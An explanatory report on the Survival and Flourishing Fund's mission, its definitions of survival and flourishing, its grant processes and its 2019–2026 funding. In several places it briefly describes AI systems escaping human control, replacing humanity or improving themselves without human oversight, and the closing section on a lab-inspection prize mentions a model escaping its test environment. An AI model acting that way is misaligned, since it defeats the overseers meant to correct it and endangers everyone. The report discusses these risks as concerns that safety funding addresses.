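# The mission of the Survival and Flourishing Fund and what it means by "survival and flourishing"

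## What is the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and how has it worded its mission?

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) says its mission is "to support the long-term survival and flourishing of sentient life". Sentient life usually means all beings that can have experiences such as pleasure or suffering, including people, animals and possibly some future AI systems. SFF organises the evaluation of grant applications for donors. The main donor is Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who was a founding engineer of Skype and later co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies. By the end of 2025, SFF had organised about $152 million in gifts and grants, much of it for work on making advanced AI safe.

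In its early grant rounds, SFF stated this purpose with "humanity" instead of "sentient life", and it still uses the older wording in parts of its 2026 texts. It matters which one SFF means, because "sentient life" can include beings other than humans.

### Origin and structure

SFF began in 2019 by taking over grantmaking from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI). Oliver Habryka, who leads the team behind the web forum LessWrong, was helping to distribute the money in one of SFF's first rounds. He wrote in *Survival and Flourishing Fund grant applications open until October 4th* (2019) that, as he understood it, the new fund was taking over a significant part of BERI's grantmaking. By January 2020, SFF had taken over most of it.

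BERI is a nonprofit founded by the AI researcher Andrew Critch. According to his Foresight Institute biography, *Andrew Critch*, its purpose is to help research groups streamline their operations on projects relevant to "humanity's long-term survival and flourishing". The biography dates from 2022 or later, so it cannot show whether BERI or the fund used the phrase first. Critch was also involved in the fund. He and Habryka both evaluated applications at the end of 2019 (Survival and Flourishing Fund, *SFF-2019-Q4 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2019), and they later worked together to design the process and software for the fund's faster Speculation Grants.

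An existential risk, the kind in BERI's name, is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. In the part of SFF's 2026 announcement on human self-enhancement, the organisers warn that AI could replace the human species entirely, which would be extinction. In the part on freedom, they warn that AI could concentrate authority and perpetuate tyranny, which could happen without extinction. For example, if a government used AI to make itself impossible to remove, people would live on, perhaps for thousands of years, with no way to reach a better future. Tyranny that ended after fifty years would be terrible but not existential, because humanity could recover. SFF does not say how long the tyranny it fears would last.

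SFF calls itself a "virtual fund". It runs the application and evaluation processes while donors decide where to give, according to its self-description in *Apply for Funding to do Speculative AI Safety Work*, an undated listing on the Effective Altruism website. The label fits SFF better today than it did in the early rounds. In the last quarter of 2019, SFF was itself a Funder and supplied $920,000 of the round's $2.01 million, with Tallinn supplying the rest. A year later, the grants in Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2020-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2020) came to $650,000 from SFF, $250,000 from the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb and about $2.7 million from Tallinn. By the second half of 2023, SFF was no longer a Funder. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2023-H2 Grant Round Application Announcement* (2023) names Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute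 as the two Funders. Since 2024, Tallinn has been the only Funder of the main round. He also issues his own philanthropic priorities with each call, so the mission sentence is not the only stated purpose of the funding.

Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC) maintains the grant evaluation software and helps run the rounds. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* (2024) calls it Survival and Flourishing .Com. SFC takes responsibility for the effects of the grants it helps carry out, and it can decline to facilitate a recommended grant, most likely when it believes the risks outweigh the benefits. In 2026 it invited a group of outside organisations to give opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026) explains that these opinions do not bind SFC and corrects an earlier impression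 that the group could approve or veto grants.

SFF had a sister body, Survival and Flourishing (SAF), with a similar mission and overlapping leadership. SAF made grants to individuals, which SFF generally does not. SFF's *SFF org funding application for 2020-h2* (2020) suggested that individuals without a charity to receive the money might apply to SAF instead. The EA Forum's *Survival and Flourishing* paraphrases their missions as supporting "projects aiming to improve the long-term future", without specifying whose future.

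SFF's home page gives yearly totals, including $2 million for 2019, $41 million for 2024 and $35 million for 2025. The rounds listed in its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* add up to $5.4 million for 2020, $19.4 million for 2021, $18.1 million for 2022 and $42.3 million for 2023. The 2023 sum includes $9.62 million from Lightspeed Grants, a separate programme whose grants Tallinn asked SFF to include in its announcement.

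The two 2024 rounds for which SFF announced totals come to only about $24 million. That year SFF also set up an Initiative Committee, which makes grants without waiting for applications, and published a further list of funding opportunities. Money given by those routes may explain the gap between $24 million and $41 million. The 2025 figure is an expected amount. Of the $34.92 million in Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), $9.71 million is matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only as recipients raise money from other donors. For 2026 SFF estimated $20–40 million across all its rounds, but in 2025 it had expected to distribute $10–20 million and ended up recommending $34.33 million.

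### The wordings and their dates

| Date | Source | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| 2019; same phrase in the January 2020 call | *Survival and Flourishing Fund grant applications open until October 4th* | "long term flourishing and survival of humanity" |
| September 2020 | Survival and Flourishing Fund, application form | "humanity's long term prospects for survival and flourishing" |
| Undated, probably 2023 or earlier | *Apply for Funding to do Speculative AI Safety Work* | "humanity's long-term prospects for survival and flourishing" |
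| 2024 | Survival and Flourishing Fund, Main Track | "humanity's survival and flourishing" |
| 2026 | Survival and Flourishing Fund, Main Track | "humanity's survival and flourishing" |
| 2026 | Survival and Flourishing Fund, animal welfare round | "long-term survival and flourishing of sentient life" |

The phrase from 2019 is Habryka's summary of what the money was for, so little should be inferred from his putting flourishing first. The 2020 application form is better evidence of SFF's own thinking. In it, SFF asked every applicant to describe, in one to three sentences, a plan for improving humanity's prospects, and at the end thanked them for their efforts to support "the survival and flourishing of humanity". The *SFF org funding application for 2021-H2* (2021), which was due in August of that year, includes the same question.

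The undated listing was probably written after that form and before the end of 2023. SFF describes its main grant process there as biannual, and its pattern of two regular rounds a year ended in 2023.

The earliest dated page with the newer wording is the entry for SFF at GrantForward, a database of funding opportunities, last modified on 17 April 2026. SFF had adopted the phrase by then and may have done so well before, since the date is only that of a database edit. There is some sign of earlier use, because the words "sentient life" appear in the abstracts of three older SFF announcements in Pablo Stafforini's online bibliography, *SFF-2020-H1 S-process recommendations announcement*, *SFF-2020-H2 S-process recommendations announcement* and *SFF-2021-H2-process recommendations announcement* (2021).

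The abstracts are not enough to date the change to 2020, because they are undated and machine-generated. The software may have taken the phrase from another part of the fund's website at a later time. Only one of the three original announcements, for the second half of 2020, allows a comparison, and its text does not contain the phrase. SFF's own forms from 2020 and 2021 have "humanity". If SFF changed its wording once, rather than using both versions from the start, the change came between August 2021 and April 2026.

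SFF still uses the older phrase alongside the newer one. It hopes that Main Track grants in 2026 will support values "essential for humanity's survival and flourishing". Most of that sentence comes from the 2024 announcement, but somebody revised it, changing "crucial to" to "essential for", and left "humanity" in. *Freedom and Fairness Tracks*, which SFF updated on 4 March 2026, likewise calls freedom and fairness crucial to humanity's survival and flourishing, and connects this with expert warnings that AI could cause human extinction. Even the GrantForward entry pairs the sentence about sentient life with the slogan "Empowering organizations to secure humanity's future".

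SFF may not have tried to make its texts consistent, or it may now regard humanity's survival and flourishing as one part of a wider mission, and name that part when it writes about AI and human institutions. The second explanation fits the 2026 announcement somewhat better, because the organisers of the theme rounds (separate rounds for particular causes) say there that they want a future in which "sentient beings, including humanity and beyond, survive and flourish".

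### What changes when the subject is sentient life

Most obviously, the newer wording widens the concern from humanity's flourishing to that of sentient life. Suppose a system of farming fed everyone cheaply and well for the next thousand years by keeping billions of animals in misery. It would be a success for humanity's flourishing, unless the misery somehow harmed people, but it might well be a disaster for the flourishing of sentient life.

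SFF draws this consequence itself in announcing its 2026 round for animal welfare. It moves directly from the mission sentence to the statement that "we are highly confident that animals are sentient", and argues that people should extend to other sentient beings the compassion and justice they would want for themselves. It also argues that the way humanity treats animals today may shape how AI systems later treat all sentient life, including humans. Only the first argument depends on the newer wording, or at least on some commitment to animals for their own sake. The second also gives people who care only about humans a reason to treat animals well, because AI systems might learn from our example how to treat weaker creatures.

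Read on its own, the newer sentence sets a higher standard for flourishing than the older one but a lower standard for survival, because the survival of sentient life, taken literally, doesn't require any humans. If a pandemic killed every person on Earth but spared the other mammals and the birds, sentient life would have survived. If AI systems that could feel replaced us and enjoyed themselves, sentient life might even be said to flourish.

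SFF plainly does not intend the weaker reading. Its organisers write in the announcement for the self-enhancement round that "AI could entirely replace the human species, and we don't want that". They make no exception for replacements that are sentient or happy. Together with the phrase "including humanity and beyond", this suggests that SFF means to extend its concern to other beings while still caring whether humans in particular survive. This is an inference from the surrounding texts, since the mission sentence alone does not make it clear.

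The definition of existential risk raises a similar problem, because it usually refers to humanity. Forethought, a research organisation for which SFF recommended $103,000 in 2025, uses a definition that mentions no species. *Better Futures* (2025), which Forethought published, defines an existential catastrophe as "a near-total loss of value this century", where value means the difference that intelligent life from Earth makes to the value of the universe. On that definition, the replacement of humanity by other minds would be an existential catastrophe only if little of value came of it. Someone who holds only the newer mission could accept this, but the organisers of the self-enhancement round apparently could not, at least without further argument.

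SFF's older wording favoured humans when their interests conflicted with those of other sentient beings, because it left those beings out. The newer wording includes them but doesn't specify how much weight their interests get, and SFF gives no ranking in its 2026 announcement. It does give estimated budgets of $2–4 million for the animal welfare round and $10–20 million for the Main Track.

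## What do "survival" and "flourishing" mean in the fund's own texts?

SFF does not define either word. The general FAQ of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026) describes SFF only as a website that helps direct donations to organisations "concerned with the survival and flourishing of humanity". It gives SFC, the company that helps run the rounds, a wider purpose that includes "humanity and other sentient beings". SFF's home page uses both wordings of the mission without explaining either. It credits Andrew Critch with establishing SFF, with Tallinn's support, but does not connect the mission to his writing about AI.

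The best evidence is the reasons SFF gives for each part of its 2026 grant round. However, SFF wrote them to attract applicants, and it asked for feedback on the theme round announcements to help decide their final wording, so any single phrase in them is weak evidence of what SFF means.

### Survival and extinction

SFF is clearest about survival in its announcement for the human self-enhancement round, where it warns that AI "could entirely replace the human species" if humanity isn't careful. To support this, it quotes a one-sentence statement from 2023, signed by heads of major AI companies and some of the most cited AI researchers, that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.

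The signatories did not say how AI might cause extinction or how likely it was, and they did not mention replacement. AI could cause extinction without replacing us, for example if terrorists used it to design a virus that killed everyone. But the organisers seem to have in mind a world where AI systems carry on without us. SFF also puts the experts' view more strongly than the statement does. In *S-Process Tracks* (2026), its page on freedom and fairness, SFF writes that leading experts have acknowledged "an extinction-level threat to humanity".

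Tallinn's own warnings are more urgent. In December 2026 he told the BBC that humans could die out within a few years if governments fail to bring AI under control, according to The Brussels Times' *Skype co-founder fears human exctinction due to AI* (2026). He wants a moratorium on training further models because they could begin improving their own capabilities without human intervention. He would let people keep using existing models in the meantime, Daily Baltic's *Jaan Tallinn warns AI could threaten humanity with extinction* (2026) reports. *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training* (Dina, 2026) quotes him as saying of AI training, "That process needs to stop". Tallinn is a major investor in Anthropic, which would have to stop training too, so he appears to be arguing against his own financial interest.

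Tallinn gives his own views in these interviews, and he is no longer the fund's only donor. The 2026 Main Round also drew on money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. But Tallinn's remarks help explain why a fund concerned with "long-term" survival spends so much on the present. If humanity might die out in the next few years, its prospects in the year 3000 depend mostly on what people do now.

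Tallinn also seems to have a strict idea of what threatens survival. In the Future of Life Institute's *Jaan Tallinn on Avoiding Civilizational Pitfalls and Surviving the 21st Century* (2021), he ranked AI first among existential risks, synthetic biology second, and "unknown unknowns" third. He did not include nuclear weapons, though he thought they were arguably a clear existential danger in the decade up to the mid-1940s, when nobody knew whether the planet would survive the first detonation. By that standard, a nuclear war that killed a billion people would be horrific but would not threaten humanity's survival.

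### Self-enhancement as a way to survive

The organisers of the round present human self-enhancement as a means of survival as well as flourishing. They begin with ordinary things that let people improve their own bodies and minds, such as clothing, antibiotics and eyeglasses. They then argue that global demand for intelligence is very unlikely to fall soon, because people have used intelligence to produce vaccines, clean water and safer childbirth, and still suffer from disease. If human brains can't meet that demand, machines presumably will. More intelligent humans would have another way to "keep pace with AI, both economically and ecologically", in the fund's words.

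The difficulty is that an AI would run much faster than humans, between a million and a billion times faster by Tallinn's 2021 estimate. He thought that better connections between brains and computers would not close the gap, and that to compete we would need to copy human minds onto computers and run them faster. He did not expect this to be possible before somebody built a powerful AI from scratch.

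Tallinn saw another use for enhancement. It is plausibly easier to build an AI that doesn't share our aims than one that does, and a species just clever enough to build any advanced AI will probably build the easier kind. More intelligent people would have a larger margin for error. So enhancement could help humanity survive even if no human ever outpaced a machine, as long as it came before the most dangerous systems. That condition is harder to meet in 2026 than it was when he gave the Future of Life Institute the interview, and harder still if he is right that extinction could be a few years away.

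### What if sentient AI outlived us?

Read literally, the mission would succeed if humans died out in 2100 and sentient AI systems took over the Earth and led rich and happy lives for a million years. But the organisers of the self-enhancement round say of AI replacing us, "we don't want that".

SFF does not explain how these fit together. There are several ways to reconcile them, all of which are interpretations.

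SFF may want humanity and other sentient beings each to survive and flourish, so that happy AI systems could not make up for human extinction. This reading fits the FAQ's phrase "humanity and other sentient beings". But SFF would probably have to give humanity a special place, because if every sentient species had to survive, people would need to settle whether mosquitoes are sentient before eradicating a species that carries malaria.

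Perhaps SFF objects to the way replacement would happen. If AI systems killed eight billion people to make room for themselves, they would do a terrible injustice to sentient beings, however well things went afterwards. SFF appeals to justice and compassion in its case for animals, and the killing would violate both principles. These principles provide a weaker basis for objecting to a gentle replacement, in which people chose to have fewer children for three hundred years and left the world to AI systems.

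Or SFF may doubt that the AI systems would really be sentient. It is "highly confident" about animals but makes no such claim about AI. A civilisation of machines that felt nothing might look like a thriving one from the outside, and replacing humanity with it would be a disaster by anyone's standard of flourishing. This is a good reason for caution today, but it would no longer hold if scientists found a reliable way to detect sentience in machines.

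It is also possible that the organisers simply care about human beings and did not derive this from the mission. "We don't want that" reads more like a preference than the conclusion of an argument.

If AI systems that we knew to be sentient replaced humanity without killing anyone, people who thought humanity must be among the survivors would still object, even though those concerned only about the killing, or only that machines might feel nothing, would have no reason to. Since the organisers oppose replacement without exception, SFF most likely requires humanity to survive.

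Even then, SFF would have to decide who counts as human. If everyone uploaded their minds, the biological species would be gone, but the people might in some sense live on. The organisers ask for philosophical research on how people should use enhancement technologies, which could cover this question, but they take no position on it.

### Freedom and fairness

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) comes closest to describing flourishing when it explains what it means by a fair society and a free one. It calls a society fair "when morally arbitrary facts don't avoidably determine people's life chances". A child's place of birth is presumably such a fact. By this definition, a society is unfair if children in poor districts die of a disease that a cheap vaccine prevents in rich ones. The deaths would be unfortunate but not unfair if no vaccine existed, because nobody could have avoided them.

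A society is free when people can pursue their goals, alone or in groups, "without fear of arbitrary interference from those holding the reins of power". The word "fear" makes this a demanding standard. A lenient dictator who could jail anyone on a whim might leave almost everyone alone, but people would still have something to fear, so they would not be free.

In the Freedom Track, SFF asks for work that protects free speech, privacy, private property and freedom of association. It wants speech to be meaningfully free, which depends partly on whether anyone will hear it. A person who is allowed to post anything may still have no audience, because millions of other posts compete for attention. SFF also wants to preserve the sovereignty of self-governing territories, so that humanity can try different ways of regulating technology. It seems to value free speech and local self-government largely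 because they help people discover better ways of living.

SFF expects that AI could strengthen or weaken freedom. People could use AI to form and pursue their goals more easily, but it is also a "force-multiplier for those who wish to control others". For example, a regime that once needed thousands of informers could have AI read everybody's messages.

SFF holds that self-governing territories should respect basic human rights and not harm other territories. This limit matters a great deal for AI. A country can test an unusual rule for self-driving cars on its own roads, but it puts everyone at risk if it lets a company build an AI that escapes human control. Tallinn's moratorium would leave countries little room to experiment with rules for training AI, because a single country that opted out could defeat it.

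SFF's Fairness Track is about using AI "to empower the disempowered". SFF asks for work that gives the global majority, roughly the people of Africa, Asia and Latin America, more power over how AI affects them. It also wants to resist monopolies in advanced AI, prevent conflicts and abuses of power that arise from discrimination, and let a wider range of people help govern AI and share in its benefits. SFF fears that AI could otherwise benefit "only a privileged few" while creating risks for everyone.

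SFF justifies both tracks on grounds of survival as well as flourishing. It calls making advanced AI serve fairness and freedom a moral imperative in its own right and an "indispensable stepping-stone" to reducing future risks to humanity. Its only explanation of the claim about risk is that how highly we value freedom and fairness will affect how people develop AI. A possible fuller explanation is that a company's owners might make a fortune from a powerful AI while sharing the danger with eight billion other people, so they might accept a gamble that the public would refuse. Giving the public more power over the decision would then make everyone safer.

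But spreading power more widely could also increase the danger. If fifty companies can build a dangerous AI instead of one, any of them could make a careless mistake, and each has a reason to hurry. Tallinn said in 2021 that we get into races because other people do and then can't get out. Asked what a species without such problems would look like, he gave the Future of Life Institute the simple answer of a hive mind or some kind of top-down hierarchy, neither of which would be free by SFF's definition.

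Tallinn mentioned the UN's part in repairing the ozone layer as an example of successful coordination, and hoped that blockchains, shared records that no single party controls, could help people who don't trust each other to cooperate. He was not recommending a hierarchy. Freedom and fairness may well help humanity survive if free people can agree to hold back from dangerous projects, but until people can do that, it is too strong to call freedom and fairness "indispensable".

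### Climate change and animal welfare

SFF's case for the climate round is that rising temperatures could do increasingly serious harm to wildlife and agriculture. It asks applicants how to reach fully sustainable energy and keep ecosystems healthy, and doesn't mention human extinction. These reasons concern flourishing, though SFF doesn't use the word there. Tallinn's 2021 ranking supports this reading, because he left climate out of his top three even though the interviewer had asked about it along with AI and nuclear weapons.

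AI plays a smaller part in this round than in the others. The Survival and Flourishing Fund calls AI's present effect on the environment "tiny on a global scale", though it thinks much larger effects, good or bad, are plausible over the coming decades. AI could speed up the spread of carbon-neutral energy but also increase the demand for energy. SFF focuses on carbon emissions partly because they are relatively easy to measure. That is a practical reason, and we can learn little from it about what a flourishing world would be like. SFF doesn't say, for instance, whether a healthy forest matters in itself or only for the people and animals that depend on it.

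SFF bases the animal welfare round on its confidence that animals are sentient, but it does not say which animals. The evidence for sentience is much stronger for pigs than for shrimp or insects. Including shrimp could make the problem much larger, because people farm far more shrimp than pigs.

SFF's appeal to compassion and justice is about flourishing. Its other argument is that our treatment of animals could affect the norms, laws and training objectives that people set for AI, and through them how AI systems might one day treat humans and other sentient beings. This argument could be relevant to human survival as well.

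SFF claims only that our treatment of animals "may" shape how AI behaves. It would be hard to claim more at present, because the connection is loose. A company in a country full of factory farms could train an AI to care about animals, and a country that treats its animals kindly could still produce an AI that cares about nobody.

### Is flourishing one thing or many?

SFF hopes that Main Track grants will together support "fairness, freedom, and many other values essential for humanity's survival and flourishing". This suggests a list of values, whereas Forethought treats flourishing as a single quantity, the expected value of the future if we survive, so more of one good thing can make up for less of another.

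SFF regards freedom as essential and wants to support it "on its own merits", so it doesn't see flourishing as only a matter of pleasure. If a government used AI to keep everyone healthy, entertained and content for thousands of years, but could lock up anyone who criticised it, SFF would consider this a failure, or at least a serious loss.

"Essential" could mean that freedom is a means to flourishing, as exercise is to health, or that it is part of flourishing, as a working heart is part of being healthy. SFF's remark about a moral imperative suggests that it sees freedom and fairness as good in themselves, and probably as part of flourishing. They can only be a means to survival, since people can survive without being free, as they have for most of history.

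You could combine freedom, fairness, health and happiness into a single score by giving each a weight and adding them up. SFF gives no weights. It may think freedom and fairness don't need them, because it calls the two "mutually compatible" and blames politics for the impression that they conflict. Its definitions remove some conflicts. For example, if a court breaks up an AI monopoly under a clear and general law, it interferes with the owners' property, but not arbitrarily, so by SFF's standard it need not make anyone less free.

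Other conflicts are harder to remove. For example, a country might consider banning research on enhancing intelligence because only the rich could afford the results. It would have to weigh fairness against people's freedom to pursue their own goals and, if the organisers of the self-enhancement round are right, against losing a way for humans to keep pace with AI.

The theme rounds suggest what some of the "many other values" might be: compassion and justice in the case for animals, the health of ecosystems in the case for climate work, and human health and intelligence in the case for self-enhancement. They also suggest that flourishing differs from one kind of being to another. A hen can be better off with space to move and no pain, but she has no use for private property or a share in governing AI. If sentient AI systems ever exist, SFF's list, which it wrote mostly with humans in mind,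 may not be much help in working out what flourishing means for them.

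## How does the mission shape who can apply and what gets funded?

The mission has almost no role in SFF's formal eligibility rules. It matters more when Speculators decide which applications get into a round and when Recommenders decide how much money each should receive. Both groups also use their own judgement, so the grants depend a great deal on who is in each group.

### Who can apply

SFF's eligibility rules are mostly about legal status. A nonprofit must have charity status or a fiscal sponsor, which is an established charity that receives and manages money for it. Individual researchers must have a fiscal sponsor. A company must already be incorporated and have a bank account, and it may receive a grant or an investment.

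According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF)'s general FAQ, nonprofits can apply from most countries, but not from those the US has declared foreign adversaries. Companies normally have to be in the US, the UK, Canada or Australia. SFF may make an exception for companies elsewhere that accept stricter conditions, such as a firmer commitment to open-source development.

These rules can exclude work that would serve the mission. The US government classes China as a foreign adversary, so a nonprofit in Beijing presumably could not get a grant, even if it had good ideas for preventing an AI disaster. SFF can still support work on China done outside the country. In 2026, it recommended about $1.6 million for the Oxford China Policy Lab.

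By default, recipients must also release what they make under open licences, so that anyone can use it. SFF makes exceptions where openness could weaken a safety measure. For example, a team designing a seal that reveals tampering with a computer chip might need to keep the design secret.

### Speculation Grants

An application that meets these rules also needs a Speculation Grant to be sure of a place in a round. Every applicant requests one automatically by filling in the form. Tallinn or an SFF adviser chooses the Speculators who approve these grants. According to SFF's 2026 call, Speculators balance SFF's mission, Tallinn's philanthropic priorities and their own reasoning.

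According to the same call, over 95% of applications evaluated in past rounds received a Speculation Grant. This shows that applications are rarely evaluated without one, but it doesn't show what share of applicants get one. Suppose 400 organisations apply, 100 get Speculation Grants, and Recommenders add two others. About 98% of the 102 evaluated applications would have Speculation Grants, even though Speculators had turned down three quarters of the applicants.

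Tallinn has published his philanthropic policies for years. In *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge*, he announced a page explaining them and a concrete commitment for 2020 to 2024. He gave separate guidance for SFF's 2026 round. His call for a moratorium on training new AI models suggests what worries him most now, and some of his 2026 grants are consistent with it. For example, $1,017,000 of his money is for PauseAI Global, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. But Recommenders had a large say in that grant, so it is only weak evidence of his own priorities.

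Speculators also have a reason to think about what Recommenders will want, because SFF raises or lowers each Speculator's budget according to how highly the next round's Recommenders value that Speculator's grants. In February 2025 there were about 40 Speculators, with a combined budget of roughly $20 million, according to *SFF's Speculation Grants Program*. The budgets are entries in a spreadsheet, and Speculators never receive the money themselves.

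The calculation starts with the most valuable dollar that Tallinn grants in the round. SFF's software works out how many dollars of that quality a Speculation Grant was worth. It then multiplies the answer by a factor that depends on how much money Tallinn wants to put back into the programme:

settlement = value of this grant × (Tallinn's total settlement budget ÷ total value of all Speculation Grants)

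In SFF's example, a Speculator called Alice has $200,000 and grants $50,000 to an institute, leaving her with $150,000. The Recommenders later judge the grant worth $33,000 of the round's best dollars. If Tallinn's settlement budget is three times the total value of the grants, Alice gets back $99,000 and ends up with $249,000. If they judged it worth only $10,000, she would get back $30,000 and end up with $180,000. SFF leaves out Alice's own opinion if she is also a Recommender.

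This system rewards Speculators who spot good projects early, but it may also make them cautious about unusual ones. A Speculator who thinks the mission requires helping farmed fish can spend her budget on fish, but her budget will shrink if the Recommenders care mainly about AI. The theme rounds could reduce this problem, because Recommenders who know about animal welfare would evaluate the fish project. The project would still have to get past the Speculators, who don't specialise in particular rounds. Eighteen Speculators had agreed to be named by early 2025, and nearly all of them are known for work on AI or its risks.

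### How the S-Process divides the money

In the S-Process, each Recommender estimates how much good the first dollar to an application would do, and how quickly the value of further dollars falls. The Funder makes similar estimates about giving each Recommender more money to direct. Software then simulates handing out the money in small amounts. Each amount goes to the Recommender the Funder values most at that point, then to the application that Recommender values most. In 2025 Tallinn could also adjust the results.

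One enthusiastic Recommender can therefore be enough to get a project funded. If five Recommenders think a project is worthless and the sixth thinks it is the best in the round, it will probably get some money, though it would lose a vote by five to one. The Survival and Flourishing Fund designed the process to favour projects that "at least one Recommender is excited to fund". Its FAQ calls this approach hits-based giving, which means accepting many failures for the sake of a few great successes.

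Recommenders may publicly object to a grant, but an objection does not block it. At least two objected to the 2025 recommendation for Ovelle Bio, a fertility company, but its recommended grant was still $667,000.

This is a practical way to serve a mission whose main words SFF has not defined. One Recommender may think flourishing is mostly about freedom and another may think it is mostly about health, and each can support what they believe in without agreeing on a definition. The disadvantage is that funding depends heavily on who SFF invites, and SFF acknowledges in its FAQ that each round's outcome varies with its reviewers.

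Tallinn still has influence over what gets funded, even though Recommenders are, in the words of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), "free to choose to support applications outside of these priority areas", meaning his. SFF draws up the list of candidates for Recommender together with its Funders, and a Funder who distrusts a Recommender's judgement can give that person very little money to direct. Funders can also make grants that the process did not recommend.

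SFF has little way of knowing whether the grants served the mission. It generally doesn't follow what recipients do afterwards, though whoever pays the grant may require reports. Many organisations apply again, which gives recommenders some chance to notice failures.

### Why did the Freedom panel fund so much?

The amounts recommended can differ widely from SFF's plans. In 2025, SFF estimated the same amount for its Freedom and Fairness panels, each with three Recommenders, but the Freedom panel recommended nearly eight times as much.

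| Source of the recommendations, 2025 | Estimate | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Main panel | $6–12 million | $14.97 million |
| Freedom panel | $2–4 million | $13.99 million |
| Fairness panel | $2–4 million | $1.80 million |
| Average of all Recommenders' estimates, treated as an extra Recommender | none given | $3.58 million |

The grants don't support the conclusion that Tallinn cares much more about freedom than about fairness. The Freedom Recommenders gave their largest amount, $1,561,000, to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit best known for its long-standing warnings that superhuman AI could kill everyone. The Main Recommenders, who might be expected to fund work on survival, gave MIRI $46,000, and the Fairness Recommenders gave it nothing. The Freedom Recommenders' recommendation was for general support, so MIRI did not have to spend any of the money on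 freedom.

The Main panel's figure may be low because two of its six members, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, run MIRI. If they stepped aside when the panel considered MIRI, only four people were left to support it. MIRI also took $1,392,000 of its total as a matching pledge, and the software boosted applications that accepted such pledges.

Applicants could flag their work as relevant to freedom, fairness, both or neither. Those who flagged only freedom were recommended $1.11 million, and those who flagged both were recommended $10.71 million. Even if the Freedom panel supplied all of this money, it must have given at least $2.17 million more to applicants who did not flag freedom. Applicants who flagged only fairness were recommended $3.6 million, twice what the Fairness panel gave out in total, so other Recommenders must have supplied at least half of it.

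The panels' totals mostly reflect how much Tallinn trusted the Recommenders and how many applications they liked. A Freedom Recommender can fund research on pandemics if she thinks it is the best use of the money. SFF says Recommenders crossed the boundaries between tracks so much in 2025 that the distinctions became less meaningful.

### Where the 2025 money went

According to an outside tally, about 86% of the money recommended in 2025 was for work on AI and about 7% was for biosecurity, meaning protection against dangerous diseases, including engineered ones. The rest was for causes such as fertility, longevity, forecasting and mathematics.

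The tally puts each of 89 recommended organisations under one or two causes, based on a brief look at its website and its work in the previous two years. The lowest estimate for AI, $28.2 million, counts only organisations that clearly work mainly on AI. The highest, $30.6 million, adds the full amount for every organisation that does some work on it. The 86% figure uses the average of the two, $29.4 million. The same method gives $2.3–2.9 million for biosecurity.

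Another reader might classify some organisations differently, and a brief look at an organisation's website can't show how it will spend general support. But even the lowest estimate of AI's share of the money is 82%, so these problems don't affect the main finding.

The finding's meaning for the mission is less clear, because work on AI can serve many ends. Compassion in Machine Learning, for which SFF recommended $83,000 in 2025, tries to make AI systems give weight to the interests of animals and other sentient beings. The tally would presumably count it as AI, but it fits SFF's concern with sentient life just as well as any animal charity does. Some AI projects aim at freedom or fairness, and could matter even if AI never threatened anyone's survival.

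A few grants are hard to connect with survival. The Vitalism Charity Project, which promotes efforts to defeat ageing, got a Speculation Grant of $340,000. The Recommenders later recommended $220,000, almost all of it on the Freedom panel's advice, but under SFF's rules the project kept the larger sum. Longer lives and help with having children might well be part of flourishing. They could also help survival a little, for example if people who expected to live 200 years took more care about the next century.

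SFF has noticed that its grants are narrower than its aims. It set up the 2026 theme rounds for work that "may not have historically found support" in its earlier rounds.

### The 2026 rounds

SFF planned to distribute $14–28 million in the 2026 Main Round, with $10–20 million for the Main Track and $2–4 million each for the Freedom and Fairness tracks. It also planned to distribute $2–4 million in each of the climate, animal welfare and self-enhancement rounds. Together, those three rounds would get $6–12 million, or 30% of the planned $20–40 million total.

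The Main Round came to $63.64 million, far more than planned. The grants listed by the Survival and Flourishing Fund add up to about $34 million from Tallinn, including $9 million in matching pledges, and $29 million from Moskovitz. Tallinn's share alone exceeded the top of the estimate.

SFF expected to announce the theme rounds' recommendations by the end of November 2026. If those rounds kept to their budgets, they would make up 9–16% of the year's total instead of 30%. But SFF's rounds often exceed their budgets, so these could too. SFF reports that its 2024 round for computer hardware that could help enforce rules on AI came to $4.1 million, just above the estimate of $1–4 million. The main 2024 round came to $19.86 million, against an estimate of $5–15 million. SFF has not yet announced a total below its estimated range.

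Most of the largest 2026 grants are again for work connected with AI. Lightcone Infrastructure, the LessWrong team of Habryka, who was one of the named Speculators in 2025, has the largest total, about $3.7 million. METR, which tests what AI systems can do and how dangerous they might be, has about $2.2 million.

But the Main Round also reached further than its title might suggest:

- The Longevity Escape Velocity Foundation and Less Death, which both work against ageing, have about $2.1 million between them. Moskovitz supplies about 90% of it.
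- The Earth Species Project, which uses AI to study how animals communicate, has $111,000, although animals had their own theme round.
- The Institute for Family Studies, an American think tank that promotes marriage and family life, has $295,000 from Tallinn.
- Pronomos Capital has $250,000 from Tallinn for education and advocacy about self-governing jurisdictions, and for finding ways to relieve poverty there. This fits the Freedom Track's interest in letting territories try out their own rules.

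SFF recommended more for the two anti-ageing groups than for two biosecurity organisations, SecureBio and the SecureDNA Foundation, which together were recommended about $1.6 million, down from $2.25 million in 2025. This would be surprising if survival were always the first priority, because an engineered pandemic could threaten everyone, while ageing does not threaten the species. But the S-Process measures the value of additional dollars, not the importance of a cause, so the biosecurity groups may only have needed less money. Alternatively, some Recommenders may give flourishing a lot of weight for its own sake, but we can't tell from the amounts alone which explanation is right.

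### A prize for inspecting AI labs

SFC has also begun to look for particular projects itself. In October 2026 it offered a prize of $5–20 million to get leading AI companies to help inspect one another's safety. The inspections would focus on dangers that arise before a company releases a model, such as the model being stolen or escaping from the isolated environment where it is being tested.

Tallinn will give at least $5 million. He will also give one dollar for every two from other donors, up to another $5 million. If they give $10 million, the prize reaches its maximum of $20 million.

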